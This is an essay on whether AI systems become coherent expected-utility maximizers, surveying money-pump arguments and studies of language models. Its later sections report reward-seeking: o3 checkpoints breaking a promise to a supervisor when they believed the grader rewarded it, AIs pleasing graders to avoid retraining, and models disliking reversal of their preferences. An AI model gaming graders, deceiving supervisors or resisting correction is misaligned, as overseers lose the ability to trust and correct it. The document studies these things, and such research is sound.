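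Researchers have long doubted completeness. Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. His remark appears in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), which uses a family of utility functions to describe an agent with incomplete preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, denies that rationality requires completeness. AI developers often assume it anyway. When they collect human judgments for training, they generally make people pick one of two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes this because it leaves people no way to report that they can't compare the two.

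### A money pump for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that seems to exploit agents with preferential gaps. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the wedding album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and can keep it or trade it for B. If it trades, it can then keep B or trade it for A-minus. Its preferences permit both trades, and if it makes both, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

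However, the preferences of the agent with the egg don't require either trade, so it can stop at any point. The agent with the three drinks strictly prefers each new drink to the last, so its preferences require it to make every trade. Thornley therefore proposed that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up A may keep the album but may not take A-minus.

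Thornley showed that this rule never makes the agent choose an option it likes less than another available one, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent gave up A and now faces B and C, and B is worse than A, so the rule requires C. If C were worse than B, both options would be worse than A, and an agent that had looked ahead would have kept A. Without foresight, an agent may still lose the dollar, but Thornley would attribute the loss to its ignorance, not its preferences.

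The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Some critics thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky had used the phrase for any result showing that avoiding some kind of self-defeating behavior implies a matching kind of coherence. Shah supplied a small example: if an agent can put a price on every switch between possible worlds, and no round trip makes it lose money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that ruling out cycles is not enough to give an agent a utility function. As Shah had acknowledged, the theorem also assumes complete preferences, because an agent that can price every switch already has them. The two agreed on the mathematics but not on whether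 earlier writers had made a serious error. Shah thought an English summary always leaves out some of a theorem's conditions. That is generally true, but the condition left out here, completeness, is one the argument was meant to prove.

Other critics wanted a realistic example of a capable agent with incomplete preferences. One argued that anyone who could build such an agent could usually build an equally capable and often simpler one with complete preferences. Another thought that an agent with gaps in its preferences lacks only a tie-breaking rule. But training won't necessarily produce the simpler design, and some developers may want the gaps. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either to be shut down or to keep running, and even if it is exactly indifferent, a slight change in its situation can make it prefer one. A preferential gap would persist through such changes,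 so Thornley hopes to train agents that neither resist shutdown nor seek it.

### Whether agents would complete their own preferences

Wentworth at first agreed that incomplete preferences need not be wasteful, but was later persuaded otherwise. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell imagine that John and David have to share a pizza, and that each can veto any trade. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

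| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by trading through anchovy. The proposed remedy is a contract in which each gives up a veto with some probability.

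For example, suppose that over 100 evenings they have mushroom 60 times and are offered anchovy each time, and have anchovy 40 times and are offered pepperoni each time. With the vetoes in place, they refuse every offer. If John gives up his veto with probability two-thirds and David gives up his for certain, then on average 40 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 40 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net effect is 40 fewer mushroom pizzas and 40 more pepperoni, with the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged. John's expected total utility rises from 160 to 200 and David's from 180 to 220.

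When neither uses a veto, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which is a complete order. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can make a similar gain whenever it prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. If there are no three such options, a utility function already fits the agent's choices between definite outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell offered this argument as a sketch and listed its weak points. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and the contract may fail if the two expect different offers.

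Thornley replied that an agent that can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni can accept the anchovy for that reason, and needs no contract. If it can't see this, it won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no motive to change its preferences. A designer with more foresight might still complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, and Thornley allowed that training might do the same. But this differs from the original claim that capable agents see for themselves that incomplete preferences put them at a disadvantage.

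Even for a designer, the benefit depends on which trades are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent has no preference between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an improved version of A, and the other half, choosing A would lead to an improved version of B. If the agent picks A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p, so making it always pick A or always pick B doesn't help. If the first case has a probability of 0.6 instead, always picking B lowers the chance of a miss to 0.4, but foresight would lower it to zero.

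Subagents also can't always reach a bargain. One commenter imagined two people on a desert island and a boat with room for one. Neither would agree to let the other take the boat, and no later trade could make up for being left behind.

Sami Petersen gave Thornley's side a formal basis in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen adapted a choice rule of Bradley's so that an agent can pick any plan it finds acceptable unless that plan was, at an earlier point, strictly worse than another of the acceptable plans. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and that its preferences can stay incomplete throughout.

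One might object that such an agent would gradually start acting as if its preferences were complete, because each choice rules out others. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have chosen the hay. One critic replied that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks its plan. Petersen also proved that if an agent meets options it had never considered, its behavior can become more complete only up to a limit, and some gaps always remain.

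### How much exploitation would matter

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the whole argument in a peer-reviewed paper and concluded that it fails. Bales accepted money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence but found none for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and just as much to avoid a 0.01% chance or any smaller one, which may be unwise but isn't a guaranteed loss.

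Bales also doubted that advanced AI would avoid every kind of exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has no consistent ranking. This flaw does harm only if someone knows about it and is willing and able to exploit it, and fraudsters usually find it easier to lie than to exploit such a flaw. Removing it also takes effort and computing power that could go into other abilities. An AI with cyclic preferences might not even want a successor without them, since the successor would spend resources on things the original did not want.

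These arguments make a stronger case that an AI might keep some exploitable preferences than that it would keep many. Bales accepted a weaker conclusion, that the effort put into making AI capable will probably push it closer to expected utility maximization. But Bales agreed with Shah that we can't predict anything from this until we know something about the AI's utility function.

Wentworth later made a similar concession, though Wentworth still thought some of Thornley's arguments were not quite right. The classic theorems assume properties that a powerful agent does not obviously have. A theorem about powerful agents in general would first need a mathematical definition of a powerful agent. Wentworth prefers to start from the ability to push the world into a small number of states, and argues that this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. But real agents would at best be approximately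 efficient, and Wentworth knew of no theorem about approximate coherence, apparently because nobody had yet done the work.

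## Whether training makes AIs more like expected utility maximizers

Training could push AIs towards coherence even if no theorem proves that it must. Incoherent behavior wastes resources, and the people who build and use AI would generally prefer to avoid that waste. Grace made this argument in reply to Shah. She accepted that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so coherence rules out no behavior, but she argued that it could still make some kinds of behavior much more likely than others.

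### The cost of incoherence

One of Grace's examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves a dollar by switching to a membership limited to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could always say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it actually prefers more money and better memberships, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. It then has a reason to change if it can notice the problem and fix it.

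Grace expected developers and competition to exert similar pressure. She guessed that under this pressure, a system that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones would probably settle on about twelve. It would be very unlikely to turn into something like Shah's twitching robot. It would pursue roughly the aims it already had, but more effectively, which is at least a weak reason to expect more goal-directed AI.

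Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, humans still make inconsistent choices like those in Yudkowsky's lever example. Grace also described a system that is under no internal pressure to change. It values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. These preferences don't conflict, though an owner who values red balls the same every day might want to change them. DragonGod's doubts were largely about agents like this one, whose preferences depend on the situation. If Grace is right, such agents have little reason to change unless their preferences make somebody worse off.

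### Training on outcomes

A commenter under Shah's post thought that reinforcement learning would make AIs more like expected utility maximizers. If training scores an AI on later outcomes, strategies that keep returning it to where it started will score badly. An AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. The commenter thought that evolution had done the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they rank the things they want.

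Another commenter replied that the case for danger needs two premises: that the AI cares about outcomes, and that a highly competent AI that cares about outcomes will seek resources and power. Training might well make the first premise true, especially now that developers train AIs on tasks whose results a computer can check. The commenter strongly expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, so the commenter saw some room for designing AIs that also care about other things.

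Training on outcomes removes only the preferences that lower the score. For example, a coding agent that always names its variables after rivers would keep the habit if its programs ran just as well.

Some direct evidence supports the selection argument. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecasting results made a model's forecasts more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency. A model with inconsistent forecasts might give both rain and no rain a 60% chance. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and always pay $1, so the model would lose 20 cents.

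Andrews proposes using sure losses like this one as a penalty in training. Developers could calculate the penalty from the model's answers, without knowing whether it rained. Similar penalties would apply to choices between goods and between uncertain investments. DragonGod wrote in 2022 that no known training method selects for expected utility maximizers, and this proposal comes close to one. But Andrews would apply it to one role at a time, since a model playing a weather forecaster need not agree with the same model playing an investor. A model could also avoid every penalty and still have terrible goals.

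### Whether minds or only tasks need coherence

LessWrong users disputed what would become coherent. A skeptic observed that people who want more power over the world earn money, make influential friends and take courses, while people who want to sort out their own desires go on long walks, and some spend their whole lives sorting out their desires and achieve little else. Coherence requires self-knowledge, but capability mostly requires knowledge of the world, so an agent with limited computing power has to divide its effort between them. Humans and language models also pick up a tangle of habits long before they can examine any of them.

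Someone answered that tasks require coherence, whatever minds are like. To complete a complicated project over several months, a system has to aim all its actions at one result and not change its mind every five minutes. Developers want AI that can handle longer and longer tasks, so they are selecting for coherence.

The skeptic found this more plausible, but pointed out that the model might then be coherent only within a single task and could pursue a different aim in the next. That would be good news, because many accounts of AI risk are about goals that a model carries from one task to another.

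The skeptic added that models don't try to get more tasks or persuade people to assign them, as they might if they wanted to complete tasks in general. A researcher disagreed, citing experiments on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which following instructions could not fully explain the models' behavior. Some of the models' preferences seemed to extend beyond the task they were given.

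Developers might also choose to build agents that care about how they act. One writer described a trading system that does what a profit-maximizing trader would do, except that it makes no trade when that trader would break the law. The system has a utility function by Shah's construction, but unlike the twitching robot, it is useful because it earns whatever the other trader earns legally.

An AI that maximizes profit through legal trades alone is hard to train because profits are known daily, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The writer suggested first training a system to maximize profit, then training a second to imitate its legal trades, which might roughly double the cost. This would not help if the first system were already dangerous. The writer also didn't know how to check that an AI would keep such constraints once it could reflect on them.

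Limiting what an AI can do is not a complete answer either. Chess programs choose only among legal moves, and a commenter under Shah's post noted that none had tried to shut down other programs to get more computing power. Another commenter described how a chess program might come to do this. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may shut down some other program. If a chess program happened to use up the memory early in a game, it could gain memory this way and play better. Training would then reinforce the behavior, even if the program had no information about other programs.

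### Tests of language models' preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function fits the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², to allow for some randomness. The predicted chance that a model picks x over y is

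Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

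This is good evidence that preferences become more transitive with scale, but weaker evidence about completeness. The models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for marking two outcomes as incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but did not test for preferential gaps.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Models obeyed the axioms more often when they reasoned in writing before they answered. In further tests, the small model Qwen3-4B took a gamble almost exactly when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount. For example, a 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, so it beats a certain $5. But the model strongly preferred known odds of 50% to unknown odds, even when the expected payoffs were equal.

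The model's attitude to risk also depended on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told it to feel afraid, it almost never gambled. Emotional prompts reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly, so its choices were fairly consistent under each emotional prompt, but its preferences differed from one to another. One could say that it had a single underlying aim, to do what the prompt asked, but then the tests tell us more about the prompt than about any preference of the model's own.

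A ranking might also not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, over outcomes such as policies or saving lives in different countries. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that were not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promises.

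| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

If the models had been maximizing the fitted utilities and had believed the promises, they should have worked harder for outcomes they ranked high. They had room to improve, since a plain appeal for effort improved their work. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't simply ignore the promises, since harmful ones made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and refusals. So the rankings may guide what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

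### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. If a model fails because it pursues the wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way each time. They therefore gave models the same problems at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, the part that stays the same, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They measured incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

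For a single software test that a model either passes or fails, the calculation looks like this:

| Pass rate | Total error | Bias squared | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

In this simple case, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model can become more reliable and more "incoherent" at the same time. A high incoherence score means the remaining failures are unpredictable, even if they are few.

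The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Their errors became more random as they reasoned longer or took more actions. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, errors were more random in the longer attempts, although these succeeded about as often as the shorter ones. The pattern was therefore not due only to harder problems taking longer.

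Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

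These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning makes models obey the axioms, because Tak and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off, while the strongest effect here came from unusually long attempts with reasoning already on. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly less random in every model but Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also helped, but an agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

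The studies also measure different properties. Shah's twitching robot would have no variance, though it hardly has a goal. A person can rank holiday destinations consistently without working harder to visit the best one. An agent with a perfectly stable goal may fail at random because the task is too hard. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear correct answers, and they acknowledged that bias could dominate if developers trained a model on the wrong objective.

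### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, the objective is whatever the grader rewards, and the grader is often an automatic program. A model may learn to do the intended task, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look identical whenever the grader rewards doing the intended task.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model is reward-seeking. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of programming and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes in the style its documents said the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers used training documents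 instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models often suspect a test.

They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Their response to authorities other than the grader changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

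| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. The companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an extreme example in which a user asked for a random odd number, a stray piece of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

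To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that others had trained to cheat on tests. The gap between its two copies averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. However, the o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show how varied training may encourage reward-seeking. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 practice attempts, split evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind gets 100 chances to earn a reward, while trying to please the grader can earn one on all 1,000 attempts. With 100 kinds of task, each trick gets only ten chances. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking outcompete these tricks even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with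 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods.

A reward-seeker doesn't necessarily have one stable utility function. If a model cared only about the grader's approval in every situation, its goal would be fixed and only its beliefs about the grader would change. But Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders in programming tasks and try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation. It would then have no single ranking that covered both. Conversely, an AI with a fixed goal of its own might please the grader only to avoid being retrained, and their test can't distinguish this AI from one that values approval for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current attempts to score well by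 unintended means as "still somewhat incoherent". *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood Research, treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations, and its author doesn't expect AIs to end up with a clear-cut version of any of them.

### DragonGod's claims after four years

DragonGod relied on Turner's point that a trained system need not have reward as its goal. That point still holds, but the o3 experiments show that training can make a model give more weight to what its grader rewards.

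The suggestion that expected utility maximization is "anti-natural" has also become harder to defend. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' stated choices fit utility functions better than smaller models' do, which would be unexpected if training selected against expected utility maximization. DragonGod had asked for this kind of demonstration in 2023. DragonGod's narrower claim has held up better, since none of these experiments found a single fixed utility function that guides a model's behavior in every context.

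DragonGod also doubted that agents with changeable values would want permanent ones. Mazeika and colleagues tested something similar by including outcomes in which a model's own preferences would later be reversed. Larger models disliked these outcomes more, especially when the reversal affected a strong preference. This is some evidence against DragonGod's view. However, the researchers did not find that models resist such changes, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to assume they would.
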